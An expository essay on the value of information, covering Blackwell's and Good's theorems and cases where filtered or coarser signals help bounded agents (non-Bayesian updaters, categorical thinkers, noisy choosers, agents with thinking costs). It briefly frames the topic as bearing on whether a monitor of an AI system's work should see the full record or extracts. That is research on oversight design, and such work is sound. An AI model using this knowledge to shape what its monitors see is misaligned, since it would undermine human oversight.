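# When Less Information Helps Computationally Bounded Agents Decide Better

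## Why an ideal agent never loses by knowing more

In decision theory, the value of information is the change in a decision-maker's expected payoff from deciding with a signal instead of without it, or with a finer signal instead of a coarser one. For an ideal decision-maker, free information never has negative value, because someone who has no use for a fact can decide as if they had never heard it. Philosophers, statisticians and economists proved several versions of this result between about 1930 and 1967.

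Real decision-makers are bounded agents, meaning that they have limited computation, attention, memory, representation or data. Examples are a doctor with ten minutes per patient and a language model working through a very long file. Bounded agents sometimes decide better after a filter has removed part of what they would otherwise see. A filter is any step that selects, merges or rewrites observations before they reach the agent. Whether filtering helps matters for design choices, such as whether to give a monitor the whole record of an AI system's work or selected extracts. A monitor is a person or model that reads the record and judges whether something is wrong. This section starts with the proof for the ideal agent because each of its assumptions can fail for a real one.

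### A machine and a test

Suppose an operator must either repair a machine or leave it running. The *state* is whether the machine is faulty or sound, which the operator doesn't know. The *prior* is the probability the operator gives each state before any test, here one half. A *signal*, which statisticians also call an experiment, is an observation whose probabilities depend on the state. After seeing the signal, the operator uses Bayes' rule to update the prior to a *posterior*. The *payoff* is a number for each combination of action and state, here 1 for repairing a faulty machine or leaving a sound one running, and 0 for either mistake.

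A test gives the right result 90% of the time, whichever state the machine is in. After the result "faulty", the posterior probability of a fault is (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9. After "sound", it is 0.1. The operator's best choice is to act on the result, which gives her an expected payoff of 0.9. Without the test, her best expected payoff is 0.5, so the test is worth 0.4 to her. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, shows more generally that with an even prior and these payoffs, a test that is right with probability q gives an expected payoff of q and is worth q − ½.

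Now a clerk passes the results on to a second operator, but reverses one in five of them at random without inspecting the machine. The clerk's message is right with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, because it is right if the test was right and the clerk left it alone, or if the test was wrong and the clerk reversed it. The message is a *garbling* of the test, meaning a signal made from another by adding noise or merging values, without observing the state again.

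| | Test: "faulty" | Test: "sound" | Message: "faulty" | Message: "sound" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine is faulty | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| Machine is sound | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.74 |

The first operator can reproduce the second operator's signal. After each test, she tosses a coin weighted to land heads one time in five and reverses the result on heads. The resulting message has exactly the probabilities in the two right-hand columns. She can then apply any rule he uses, and in each state she will take each action with the same probability as he does. So she can match his expected payoff, whatever the payoffs are. Here she does better still without the coin, since 0.9 is more than 0.74.

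An agent with a 74% signal cannot turn it into a 90% one, because that would require reversing it with a probability of minus one third, and probabilities cannot be negative.

How much an agent loses from a garbling depends on the decision. Suppose a repair now yields 1 if the machine is faulty and loses 4 if it is sound, because stripping down a sound machine is expensive, while leaving the machine alone yields 0. A repair is then worthwhile only when the probability of a fault exceeds 80%. The operator with the test repairs when the result is "faulty" and expects ½ × (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4) = 0.25. The operator with the message never sees a probability of a fault above 74%, so he never repairs and expects 0. His message was worth 0.24 under the first payoffs but is worth nothing under these.

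### Blackwell's theorem

The coin argument shows that a garbling is never better than its original. The statistician David Blackwell asked whether, conversely, a signal must be a garbling of any other signal that is at least as good in every decision problem. In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), he proved that it must when there are only two states, and left the general case open. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953), he credited Sherman and Stein with settling the case of finitely many outcomes, gave a new proof, and extended the result to infinitely many outcomes.

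In its modern form the theorem makes three conditions on a pair of signals equivalent. Call the signals A and B.

1. B is a garbling of A.
2. For every prior and every set of actions and payoffs, an optimal agent expects at least as much from A as from B.
3. For every prior, the posteriors that A produces are a mean-preserving spread of those that B produces: each belief the agent might hold after B is an average of beliefs it might hold after A.

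The machine example illustrates the third condition. When the clerk's message is "faulty", the test result was "faulty" with probability 0.8 and "sound" with probability 0.2. Averaging the beliefs that those two results would justify gives 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, as before. This averaging is how noise pulls beliefs back towards the prior.

The hard part is proving that the second condition implies the first. Liang's proof considers every way in which an agent using A can make the chance of each action vary with the state. These patterns of behaviour form a closed, convex set. If B allowed a pattern outside this set, a hyperplane would separate that pattern from everything A allows. The hyperplane has one coefficient for each combination of action and state, and using these coefficients as payoffs gives a decision problem in which an agent earns strictly more with B than with A. This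 contradicts the second condition. So if B is not a garbling of A, an agent with some set of payoffs should prefer B.

Börgers (2023), in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance*, assumes that the agent has a coin or other randomizing device independent of the state, because otherwise a signal of pure noise would widen the agent's options and look useful. But an agent that maximizes expected payoff never needs to randomize. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains that such an agent does best by picking an optimal action at each posterior, and that randomness matters only for imitating the worse signal exactly.

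The theorem's ranking, called the *Blackwell order*, leaves many pairs of signals unranked. For example, if a machine can be sound, worn or cracked, one inspection might separate sound machines from the rest and another cracked machines from the rest. Neither inspection is a garbling of the other, and which is more useful to an operator depends on what she has at stake.

Filters are an easier case, because a filter that works only from its input always produces a garbling of that input. An extract from a record therefore ranks below the record or level with it, however skilfully someone chose the passages. The exception is an extract made by an editor who knows something relevant that is not in the record, because the choice of passages can then carry new information. A *recoding*, such as decrypting a file, changes the form of information without losing any. The two versions are garblings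 of each other, so they rank level, and an ideal agent does equally well with either.

### Good's theorem

Blackwell's theorem compares two signals, whereas I. J. Good, a British statistician, considered a single free observation that an agent can choose whether to make. In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less, if each is correct relative to its own evidence. Good answered in a three-page note in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the argument further back, to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, and Leonard Savage's 1954 *Foundations of Statistics*.

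The shortest proof goes through the convexity of the maximum. Let p be a belief, that is, a probability for each state, and let V(p) be the expected payoff of the best action under that belief:

V(p) = max over actions a of Σ p(state) × u(a, state)

Take any two beliefs p and r, and mix them in proportions λ and 1 − λ. Let â be the best action under the mixed belief. Expected payoffs are linear in probabilities, so the payoff of â under the mixture is λ times its payoff under p plus 1 − λ times its payoff under r. But an agent that held p outright could choose the best action for p, which does at least as well there as â, and the same goes for r. Hence

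V(λp + (1 − λ)r) ≤ λV(p) + (1 − λ)V(r)

which is what it means for V to be convex. The other ingredient is that posteriors average out to the prior. Weight each posterior by the probability of the signal that leads to it, add them up, and the result is the belief the agent started with. Putting the two together, with p(s) for the posterior after signal s and P(s) for the probability of that signal, gives

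Σ P(s) V(p(s)) ≥ V(p)

The left side is the expected payoff of looking and then deciding, and the right side is the payoff of deciding now. For the machine with its first set of payoffs, V is the larger of p and 1 − p. Its graph is V-shaped, with a minimum of ½ at the even prior. The test moves the operator's belief to 0.9 or 0.1, and V is 0.9 at both.

Good's own version of the argument uses the fact that a sum of maxima is at least as large as the maximum of the sum. Ahmed and Salow illustrate this with taxes in *Don't Look Now*. A government that picks the best tax regime for each US state separately does at least as well, by its own measure, as one that must apply a single regime to the whole country. The states correspond to possible observations, and the value of looking comes from being free to choose separately for each one.

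The inequality is strict unless one action is best whatever the observation. Liang gives an example of a tie, in which the operator runs a 75% accurate test twice on the machine, with an even prior and the first payoffs. If the second result agrees with the first, her belief that the first is correct rises to 90%. If it disagrees, that belief falls back to 50%. She gains nothing in either case by departing from the first result, so the second run is worth nothing even though it changes her beliefs.

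The theorem also does not promise that looking will turn out well on a given occasion. If the prior probability of a fault rises to 60%, an operator with no test always repairs and is right 60% of the time. With the 90% test she is right 90% of the time, but in 6% of cases the machine is faulty, the test shows "sound", and she makes a mistake she would have avoided without the test. The 36% of cases in which the test stops a needless repair more than make up for these. A single anecdote of someone misled by an extra fact is therefore no evidence against Good, though a loss on average would be.

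Strictly, the proof concerns gathering new evidence, whereas Ayer had asked about using evidence one already has. Good replied that consulting one's own record is itself an observation. As long as consulting it takes almost no effort, it is worth continuing until the whole record has been used. An ideal reader should therefore choose the full record over an extract. Graves, in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the result to agents that update on information they do not learn for certain.

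### Harms with other causes

Free information can also hurt for reasons unrelated to an agent's limits, which are a separate subject. One is that other people may react to it. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, argued that a community of identical traders should pay nothing to learn together which future state will occur. In strategic settings, the value of information can even be negative. Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, retells a game by Martin Osborne in which a player earns 2 when neither side knows the state, but at most 1.5 once she learns it and her opponent knows that she has. Information can also affect the payoff directly, as when a patient dreads a diagnosis. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, notes that Good's proof assumes learning does not change what the acts are worth. A person whose preferences shift over time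 may avoid a fact for fear of what a later self will do with it. Information can also hurt agents with imprecise probabilities, who hold a range of values instead of a single number. In Wheeler's example, such an agent puts Germany's chance of winning the World Cup anywhere between 10% and 90%, and may bet one euro that Germany's win and a fair coin's heads will either both happen or both fail. Before the toss, the chance of winning the bet is exactly one half and the bet is worth 0. After the toss, whichever way the coin lands, the chance is anywhere from 10% to 90% and the worst-case expectation is −0.80 euros. An agent that judges by worst cases would then rather pay 0.50 euros to avoid the bet, so it prefers not to see the coin. The ability to commit in advance matters a good deal here, since Li and Zhou (2015), in *Blackwell’s Informativeness Ranking with Uncertainty Averse Preferences*,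 show that Blackwell's ranking holds for a broad class of uncertainty-averse agents who can bind themselves to a plan.

### What the proof assumes

If we set those harms aside, a single agent that decides worse on average with a finer signal must violate at least one of the proof's five assumptions.

1. The agent updates correctly. Bayes' rule is what makes the posteriors average out to the prior. Under non-Bayesian updating, such as overreaction to a striking result, they need not, and the second step of the proof fails.

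2. The agent chooses optimally, from among all possible rules that lead from signals to actions. V is a maximum, and the payoff of an agent that chooses by habit or with errors lies below V and need not be convex. The same trouble affects an agent that can apply only certain kinds of rule to what it sees. What counts for it is usable information, meaning how much a signal improves the predictions of that restricted set of models.

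3. Processing is free. Ahmed and Salow stress that this rules out costs in time and lost opportunities as well as money. It also rules out the cost of thinking. Savage saw how strange the requirement is: a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π must, to comply with his theory, compute the digit, even if the work costs more than the prize. An agent for which attention is costly has to subtract that cost from the left-hand side of Good's inequality, and the inequality can then reverse.

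4. The agent can ignore the signal. Savage rested his own version of the argument on this alone: "the person is free to ignore the observation." Every plan open to the agent before looking is still open afterwards, so the best plan cannot have become worse. Take that freedom away from the operator who receives the clerk's messages. Under the second set of payoffs, a standing order to repair on every "faulty" message gives him ½ × (0.74 × 1 − 0.26 × 4) = −0.15, where with no messages at all he would have had 0.

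5. The agent knows the probability model, that is, the right prior and the right chance of each signal in each state. An operator who mistakes the clerk's messages for the original test results applies Bayes' rule without a slip and arrives at 90% where the truth is 74%. She repairs on every "faulty" message, expecting 0.25, and gets −0.15.

The last two items produce the same loss for different reasons, and the difference matters for any remedy. The operator under orders knows that the messages are useless to him but cannot ignore them. Savage's freedom to ignore information protects an agent only if the agent can tell when to use it, and the operator with the wrong model sees no reason to ignore the messages even though he is free to.

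Ahmed and Salow describe a stranger failure, in which the agent does not know exactly which signal it has received. A clock has one hand, sixty possible positions and no markings. A glance narrows the position down to three neighbouring ones, with the true one in the middle. The viewer can bet that the position is odd or that it is even, and each bet costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if it wins. Before she looks, each bet has a 50% chance of winning, so neither is worth buying. If the hand is at 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54, two of which are even, so she bets on "even" and loses. She buys the losing bet wherever the hand is, so looking is certain to lose her 60 cents. A viewer who knew which three positions the glance had left open could pick the middle one and win every time. The loss depends on the viewer treating the three positions as equally likely. Ahmed and Salow consider the objection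 that a real viewer would favour the middle position. If she gives it a probability of 80%, she buys the winning bet and gains by looking.

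## Agents that update or choose imperfectly

A better signal can lead an agent to decide worse if the agent updates its beliefs by the wrong amount or makes errors in choosing. This can happen even when the agent knows the prior and the accuracy of every signal, and thinking takes no effort. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, asks which updating rules avoid this.

An *updating rule* assigns a belief to every result of every signal. Whitmeyer focuses on rules that distort beliefs systematically, meaning that the agent's new belief depends only on the Bayesian posterior. If two results would both lead an ideal agent to a belief of 70%, they lead this agent to the same belief as each other, which may be 60% or 85%. The agent then takes the best action for that belief.

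### Moving halfway

In Whitmeyer's example, the state is 0 or 1, with equal prior probability. Waiting yields 0 in both states. Acting yields 20 in state 1 and −30 in state 0. If state 1 has probability p, the expected payoff from acting is 50p − 30, so acting is better than waiting when p exceeds 60%.

A coarse signal has two possible results. The first has probability 1/3 and gives a Bayesian a posterior of 0, and the second has probability 2/3 and gives her a posterior of 3/4. A finer signal splits the second result into two equally likely ones, with posteriors of 5/8 and 7/8. The coarse signal is a garbling of the finer one, because merging those two results gives a posterior of 3/4, the average of 5/8 and 7/8.

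A Bayesian acts at posteriors of 5/8, 3/4 and 7/8, so the split never changes her action. Her expected payoff is 2/3 × 7.5 = 5 from the coarse signal and 1/3 × 1.25 + 1/3 × 13.75 = 5 from the finer one. A second agent moves only halfway from the prior to the Bayesian posterior.

| Bayesian posterior | Agent's belief | Agent's choice | True expected payoff of acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/4 | wait | −30 |
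| 5/8 | 9/16 | wait | 1.25 |
| 3/4 | 5/8 | act | 7.5 |
| 7/8 | 11/16 | act | 13.75 |

With the coarse signal, this agent acts whenever the Bayesian does and also earns 5. With the finer signal, it waits when the Bayesian's belief is 5/8, because its own belief is only 9/16, below the 60% threshold. It therefore earns only 13.75 / 3, or about 4.58. Merging the two results helps because the stronger evidence raises the agent's belief above the threshold even when the weaker result occurred. The agent would earn more if it forgot which of the two results it saw, but it has no reason to do so because it judges waiting to be right at 9/16.

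### Underreaction and overreaction

The halfway agent still gains a lot from the finer signal, because with no signal it would wait and get 0. The same holds for every agent that *underreacts*, meaning its belief always lies between the prior and the Bayesian posterior. Whitmeyer attributes this result to a 1997 paper by Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin and a 2023 paper by Luca Braghieri.

Suppose a signal moves an underreacting agent from its default, the action it would take with no signal, to a different action. The new action's advantage over the default is a linear function of the belief. This advantage is zero or negative at the prior, because the default was best there, and zero or positive at the agent's new belief, because the agent switched. The Bayesian posterior lies further along the same straight line. Since the advantage is linear and did not fall between the prior and the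 agent's new belief, it does not fall between that belief and the Bayesian posterior. The new action is therefore at least as good as the default at the Bayesian posterior too. An underreacting agent can miss a switch that it should have made, but then it keeps its default.

The guarantee covers only comparisons with no signal. Under the coarse signal, the halfway agent gives up its default of waiting at 3/4, and the finer signal makes it wait again in half of those cases.

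An agent *overreacts* if its belief moves past the Bayesian posterior. With the same payoffs, a signal might move a Bayesian's belief to 0 with probability 1/9 and to 9/16 with probability 8/9. At 9/16, acting loses 1.875 on average, so the Bayesian waits after either result and expects 0. Whitmeyer's overreacting agent moves to 5/8 instead of 9/16, twice as far from the prior, and acts. Its true expected payoff is 8/9 × (−1.875), or about −1.67, compared with 0 without the signal. Multiplying all the payoffs by 100 raises the expected loss to about 167, and for any overreacting agent and any size of loss, some decision produces a loss at least that large.

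Withholding a signal altogether can therefore help an agent that overreacts to it, but never one that underreacts. Merging some of the signal's results may still help an agent that underreacts.

### Why Bayes' rule is almost alone

Whitmeyer calls an updating rule *Blackwell monotone* if making a signal more informative, in Blackwell's order, never lowers the agent's true expected payoff in any decision problem. The rule is *strictly* monotone if, in addition, every strict improvement in the signal raises that payoff in at least one problem. His main theorem is that Bayes' rule is the only strictly monotone rule among those that distort beliefs systematically.

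Let W(p) be the true expected payoff, at Bayesian posterior p, of the action the agent actually takes. Better signals always help if and only if W is convex, as V was for the ideal agent. The halfway agent's belief reaches 60% when the Bayesian posterior reaches 70%, so W is 0 up to 70% and then jumps to 5. An agent that doubles every movement of belief reaches 60% when the posterior is only 55%, so W drops from 0 to −2.5 there. A convex function cannot jump at an interior point, so W is not convex for either agent.

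This argument extends to any rule that is wrong somewhere. Suppose that at a Bayesian posterior x the agent holds a different belief, y, and faces a decision between two actions that are equally good at y but not at x. If the agent's belief varied at all as the posterior moved slightly around x, tiny changes in the evidence could switch the agent from one action to the other. W would then jump, because the actions' true payoffs at x differ by a fixed amount. To avoid this, the agent must hold exactly y for every posterior near x. The agent then cannot respond to a signal that distinguishes those posteriors, so some improvements in information never benefit it in any decision, and the rule is not strictly monotone.

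Conservative updating and confirmation bias fail the test. So does the economist David Grether's widely used model, in which agents give the wrong weight to the prior or the evidence. Whitmeyer's theorem makes it unnecessary to check such rules one by one.

If we drop the word "strictly", a few rules with flat stretches also qualify. With three or more states, the only such rule is one under which the agent never changes its mind, setting aside beliefs that rule some state out entirely. With two states, an agent can also show *extreme-belief aversion*: it updates correctly between two limits, say 20% and 80%, and stops at the limit when the evidence goes further. Such an agent behaves like a Bayesian who cannot take the actions that are best only at extreme beliefs, and a Bayesian with fewer actions still gains from information. In the example above, the 80% limit changes nothing. If acting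 were worthwhile only above 90%, the agent would always wait and would expect 0 from every signal, so it would miss gains but never be worse off with a better signal.

The number of states matters because it determines the shape of the set of beliefs. A flat stretch can end only at y, the belief the agent holds throughout it, because at any other edge the agent would still be wrong and the stretch would have to continue. With two states, beliefs lie along a line, where a single point can mark the end of a stretch, but with three states they fill a triangle, where a single point cannot separate one region from the rest.

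Whitmeyer also constructs a strictly monotone rule other than Bayes' by letting the distortion depend on the whole signal. The agent has extreme-belief aversion, but the limits on its beliefs widen as the signal becomes more informative. With an even prior, its belief would move to 61.5% after a test that is right 74% of the time, 82% after a 90% test, and 98% after a 99% test. To follow this rule, the agent must consider how informative the results it did not see would have been. If its belief may depend only on how probable the observed result was in each state, and it keeps its prior when a signal is uninformative, Bayes' rule is again the only strictly monotone rule.

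### Whose belief counts

So far the score has been the agent's true expected payoff, calculated from the Bayesian posterior. Whitmeyer calls this a paternalistic standard and compares it with scoring each choice by the belief the agent holds when choosing. By that second standard, a signal is never worse than none, because the agent leaves its default only when its own belief favours doing so. Better signals always score at least as well, and sometimes strictly better, if and only if the distortion is affine and one-to-one. Affine means that the agent's belief is a fixed linear transformation of the Bayesian posterior plus a constant, and one-to-one means that different posteriors lead to different beliefs.

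The halfway agent meets this condition, since its belief is half the Bayesian posterior plus 1/4. By its own beliefs, the coarse signal is worth 2/3 × 1.25, or about 0.83, and the finer one 1/3 × 4.375, or about 1.46. It would pay to switch to the finer signal, although switching lowers its true earnings from 5 to 4.58. The overreacting agent values at 1.11 the signal that reduces its earnings by 1.67. An agent's request for more detail is therefore weak evidence that detail would improve its decisions.

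Agents that update in an orderly but non-Bayesian way can also lose from a better signal. Yang and Yang (2026), in *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling*, ask under which updating rules ranking signals by garbling still matches some ranking by value. They find that it does under "divisible" rules, where the agent in effect translates its beliefs to another scale, applies Bayes' rule there and translates back. But those values are payoffs from decision problems only under Bayes' rule itself. Under any other divisible rule, the agent can still do worse with a better signal.

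### Thinking in categories

Many people do not hold finely graded probabilities. A juror, for example, may ask only whether the evidence meets a standard of proof. *Coarse Bayesian Updating* (Jakobsen 2025) models such an agent by dividing all possible beliefs into *cells*, each with one *representative belief*. The prior is one of the representatives. After a signal, the agent works out which cell contains the Bayesian posterior and adopts that cell's representative. One reason to update this way is that the agent need not calculate the posterior exactly. The best policy in Wilson's (2014) model of an agent with limited memory also produces cells of this kind.

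Suppose an operator must decide whether to repair a machine that has an even chance of being faulty. She sorts evidence into three categories by the chance of a fault it implies. If that chance is below one third, she believes it is 10%. If it is between one third and two thirds, she believes it is 50%, and if it is above two thirds, she believes it is 90%. She therefore overreacts to evidence that implies a 74% chance and underreacts to evidence that implies a 97% chance. Whether a better signal can hurt her depends on how likely a fault must be for a repair to break even.

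| Repair breaks even at | She repairs above | Effect of a better signal |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 66.7% | Can hurt, because she repairs too late |
| 66.7% | 66.7% | Never hurts |
| 80% | 66.7% | Can hurt, because she repairs too early |
| 95% | never | Makes no difference |

The 80% row uses the same payoffs as the case of the operator with standing orders, who lost 0.15 on average by obeying the clerk's messages. This operator has no orders but loses the same amount, because a "faulty" message makes her jump to 90% and repair.

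Jakobsen gives the general condition for agents whose cells all have some width and whose representative beliefs lie strictly inside them. In a given decision, better signals never make such an agent worse off if and only if it makes the same choices as a Bayesian limited to the actions the agent ever takes. In the 95% row, the operator never repairs, and a Bayesian who could not repair would do the same. Whitmeyer finds essentially the same condition for any systematic distortion in a single decision.

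Since the match has to be exact, Jakobsen expects violations to be common. There are exceptions with two states, such as an agent that holds one belief unless a signal completely rules out a particular state, but slight changes to the cells or representatives eliminate these exceptions. He also proves that if two such agents share a prior and benefit from exactly the same improvements in signals, they have the same cells and the same representative beliefs. An experimenter could therefore, in principle, recover someone's categories by finding out which extra details make their decisions worse.

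Giving the agent more categories can make its decisions worse. Jakobsen's counterexample can be applied to a machine that has an 80% prior chance of being faulty, where an operator gets a payoff of 1 for correctly choosing whether to repair it or leave it running. One operator believes the chance of a fault is 80% unless a signal proves the machine sound. A second operator adds a category for posteriors above 0 and below 75%, in which she believes the chance of a fault is one third. A signal leads to a posterior of 2/3 with probability 0.6 and to certainty of a fault with probability 0.4. The first operator repairs every time and is right 80% of the time. When the posterior is 2/3, the second operator leaves the machine running and is right only a third of the time. Overall she is right 60% of the time, compared with 80% if she had received no signal.

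The extra category is useful for other signals. If the doubtful posterior were 1/4 instead of 2/3, with the other result still giving certainty of a fault, she would be right 93% of the time and the cruder operator 80%. Jakobsen shows that for one agent to do at least as well as another after every result and in every decision, its cells must be finer and its beliefs must never be further from the Bayesian posterior than the other's. Each representative belief it adds must also be the only posterior in its cell, so that the agent is exactly right there.

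Errors can also build up when evidence arrives in pieces. Another of Jakobsen's examples uses a test that is right 80% of the time and an agent that takes one result at face value but ignores the other. Suppose a machine operator believes only the "sound" results. Each one multiplies her odds that the machine is sound by four, and no result lowers them. Even when the machine is faulty, a fifth of the results are "sound", so with enough tests she becomes certain of the wrong answer. The figures below assume a 60% prior probability of a fault.

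| Number of tests | Operator is right | Bayesian is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| 5 | 59.6% | 94.2% |
| 10 | 46.4% | 98.3% |

With five tests she does slightly worse than with none. Morris and Shin's guarantee doesn't apply here, even though she never overreacts to any single test, because it requires the agent's final belief to lie between the prior and the posterior that all the evidence together supports. After two "faulty" results and one "sound", the evidence favours a fault more strongly than the prior did, but she thinks a fault is less likely than she did at the start.

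### Two mistakes that offset each other

An agent may also both hold wrong beliefs about the world and misread signals. Roel and Staab (2021), in *The benefits of being misinformed*, study agents with one or both of these faults. Either fault alone lowers the agent's payoff, but an agent with both can lose less than an agent with only one.

Their leading example is a patient who may have an infection and can start treatment, do nothing, or take a test that is right 75% of the time and then decide. Without a test, treating an infected patient or leaving a healthy one alone is worth 5. The right decision after a test is worth 4, because testing has a cost, and any wrong decision is worth 0. If the true chance of infection is one half, deciding without a test is worth 2.5 on average, and testing is worth 0.75 × 4 = 3.

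Now suppose the patient misreads 40% of results without realizing it. The result he reads matches his true condition only 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 55% of the time, so his average payoff from testing is 2.2. He still takes the test because he expects a payoff of 3. If he also wrongly believes his chance of infection is 65%, he expects 3.25 from immediate treatment and skips the test.

| | Reads results correctly | Misreads 40% of results |
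|---|---|---|
| Believes 50%, which is true | Tests, gets 3.0 | Tests, gets 2.2 |
| Believes 65% | Treats at once, gets 2.5 | Treats at once, gets 2.5 |

The wrong belief leaves a careful reader 0.5 worse off but a careless one 0.3 better off, because it keeps him away from a signal he would misread. A doctor who corrected the careless patient's estimate of his risk without also correcting the misreading would make him worse off.

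Roel and Staab find that this kind of benefit arises only for naive agents, who are unaware that they misread signals. A patient who knew about his misreading and estimated his risk correctly would skip the test anyway and get 2.5. But awareness can also leave an agent worse off. Suppose the patient misreads only 10% of results, so that testing brings him 2.8, and overestimates his chance of infection at 58%. He then expects 2.9 from immediate treatment. If he is naive, he expects 3 from the test, takes it and gets 2.8. If he knows about his misreading, he correctly values the test at 2.8, but he chooses treatment because he overvalues it at 2.9, and gets 2.5.

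### Choosing with noise

Even an agent with perfect beliefs can do worse with extra information if it makes errors when choosing. Economists often model such errors with the *logit* rule, which makes the probability of each action proportional to e^(expected payoff / noise parameter). When the noise parameter is very large, the agent chooses at random, and as it shrinks to zero, the agent almost always picks the best action. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2015) uses this rule for agents of bounded rationality.

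Set the noise parameter to 1, and let one action pay 0 and the other pay an amount d. The agent chooses the second action with probability 1 / (1 + e^−d), so its expected payoff is

f(d) = d / (1 + e^−d)

If the logit agent knows only that the better action's advantage is 4 on average, it picks that action 98.2% of the time and expects 3.928. If it also learns whether the advantage is 3 or 5, each equally likely, the same action is best in both cases, so an ideal agent would expect 4 with or without this detail. The logit agent makes more mistakes when the advantage is 3 and fewer when it is 5.

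| Advantage | Chance of a mistake | Expected loss from mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.7% | 0.142 |
| 4 | 1.8% | 0.072 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.033 |

The average loss over 3 and 5 is 0.088, more than 0.072, so the agent's expected payoff falls to 3.912. The agent was already almost certain to choose well, so learning that the advantage is 5 can remove only a small remaining risk, while learning that it is 3 more than doubles that risk.

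The function f is convex when d lies between about −2.4 and 2.4 and concave outside that range. Extra detail therefore helps the agent when the two actions are close in value. If the advantage is equally likely to be 0 or 2, with an average of 1, learning which it is raises the expected payoff from 0.731 to 0.881. Detail can also help when it might reverse the choice. If the advantage is equally likely to be 9 or −1, with an average of 4, learning which it is raises the expected payoff from 3.928 to 4.365. The harm comes from facts that affect how much better an action is without affecting which action is best.

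Another of Bertschinger and colleagues' findings looks similar but has a different cause. They show that some changes to a logit agent's signal raise its payoff while lowering the *mutual information*, which measures how many bits the signal carries about the state. Their agent chooses between a safe payoff of 0 and a gamble that pays 1 or −2. An ideal agent facing the same choice can also do better with fewer bits. If the winning and losing states are equally likely, a signal that is right 70% of the time in both states carries 0.12 bits and raises the ideal agent's expected payoff by 0.05, because a favourable result lifts the chance of winning above the two thirds at which the gamble breaks even. A second signal is always favourable in the winning state and is favourable 60% of the time in the losing state. It carries 0.24 bits but does not raise the payoff, because a favourable result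 lifts the chance of winning to only 62.5%. Blackwell's theorem does not rank the two signals, because neither is a garbling of the other.

### How common the harm is

Whitmeyer proves that for nearly every non-Bayesian updating rule, there is some decision and some pair of signals for which the less informative signal gives the better result, but the theorem does not establish how often such cases arise. Jakobsen calls them common because the conditions that exclude them are so strict, but this is a claim about the range of possible agents and decisions, not a measured frequency. Bertschinger and colleagues, whose main subject is games, leave as an open question how often a change in a signal gives information negative value.

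The examples suggest that the harm from extra information depends on where the evidence falls and how the agent errs. The halfway agent chooses wrongly only when the Bayesian posterior is between 60% and 70%. If the evidence seldom lands there, the agent does almost as well as a Bayesian, whichever signal it receives. The finer signal lowers the halfway agent's payoff by about 8%, and the extra detail lowers the logit agent's by 0.4%, while an agent that overreacts can lose any amount if the stakes are high enough. Only data can show how often real evidence falls in the ranges where an agent errs.

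A filter that helps in one decision can do much more harm in another. Merging the results 5/8 and 7/8 gains the halfway agent 0.42 when the payoffs from acting are 20 or −30. If the payoffs are instead 17.5 or −32.5, acting breaks even at 65% rather than 60%. With the finer signal, the agent acts at 7/8, where its belief is 69%, and earns 3.75 on average. With the merged signal, its belief never rises above 62.5%, so it always waits and earns nothing.

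## When reading costs effort, and someone else can filter

An agent that updates by Bayes' rule and always picks the best action can still decide better with less information if reading and thinking take effort. To save effort, it leaves part of the material unread, and the part it skips may matter more to the decision than the part it reads. Someone who already knows the material can help by passing on only a selection of it.

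### Choosing an algorithm

Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, bring the cost of thinking into decision theory by letting the agent choose an algorithm instead of an action. The algorithm takes what the agent observes as its input and produces an action. It also has a *complexity* on each input, which can stand for its running time, the memory it uses, its length, or how hard it is to think of. The agent picks the algorithm M with the highest expected utility,

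Σ P(s, t) × u(s, t, action of M, complexity of M)

where s is the state, t is the observation, and the sum runs over all pairs of the two. In the simplest case u is the ordinary payoff minus a charge for complexity.

The state also determines how long each algorithm takes and whether its answers are right. These are matters of logic, so an ideal agent already knows them, but a bounded agent has to guess. Halpern and Pass therefore allow logically impossible states, such as one in which 91 is prime. Suppose someone without a computer can win $1,000 by saying correctly whether a large number is prime, lose $1,000 by answering wrongly, or take $1 for passing. If she thinks both answers are equally likely, and the calculation would take more effort than the prize is worth to her, her best choice is to pass.

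Halpern and Pass's main example is a safe that contains a secret number between 1 and 1,000. Learning the secret is worth $1,000,000, and the safe's combination is a string of 40 binary digits. By the usual definition of the value of information, the first 20 digits are worth nothing, because each possible secret has a probability of 0.001 both before and after the agent learns the digits. An agent with unlimited free computation would need no hint, because it could try all 2^40 combinations, about a trillion. But an agent with time for only 2^20 attempts, about a million, has roughly a one-in-a-million chance of opening the safe without the digits, so it expects about 95 cents. With the digits, it has only 2^20 combinations left to try and is certain to succeed. They call this gain the *value of computational information*.

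A conversation can also be worth more to an ideal agent than to one with limited computing power. In another of their examples, an agent earns 100 for guessing a number between 1 and 100. An informant multiplies two large primes, sends the agent the product, and reveals the number only if the agent finds the factors. An ideal agent gains 99 from this conversation, because its expected earnings rise from 1 to 100. An agent for which factoring takes too much computation gains almost nothing. Either agent could find the number from seven truthful answers to yes-or-no questions, by repeatedly halving the range.

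Computational information can never have negative value under Halpern and Pass's main definition, because the agent chooses the best algorithm after learning something and could always keep the old one. The definition ignores the effort of making this choice. Halpern and Pass also consider an agent that must choose its algorithm beforehand, so that one algorithm has to handle every possible message. The timing makes no difference if computation takes no effort, but it can matter a great deal if it does. For any single number, a program that just prints the right answer is an instant and correct test of whether the number is prime, but there may be no fast program that works for all numbers. If the algorithm also has no way to skip a message, processing the message can take more effort than it is worth.

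### Three reports and a verdict

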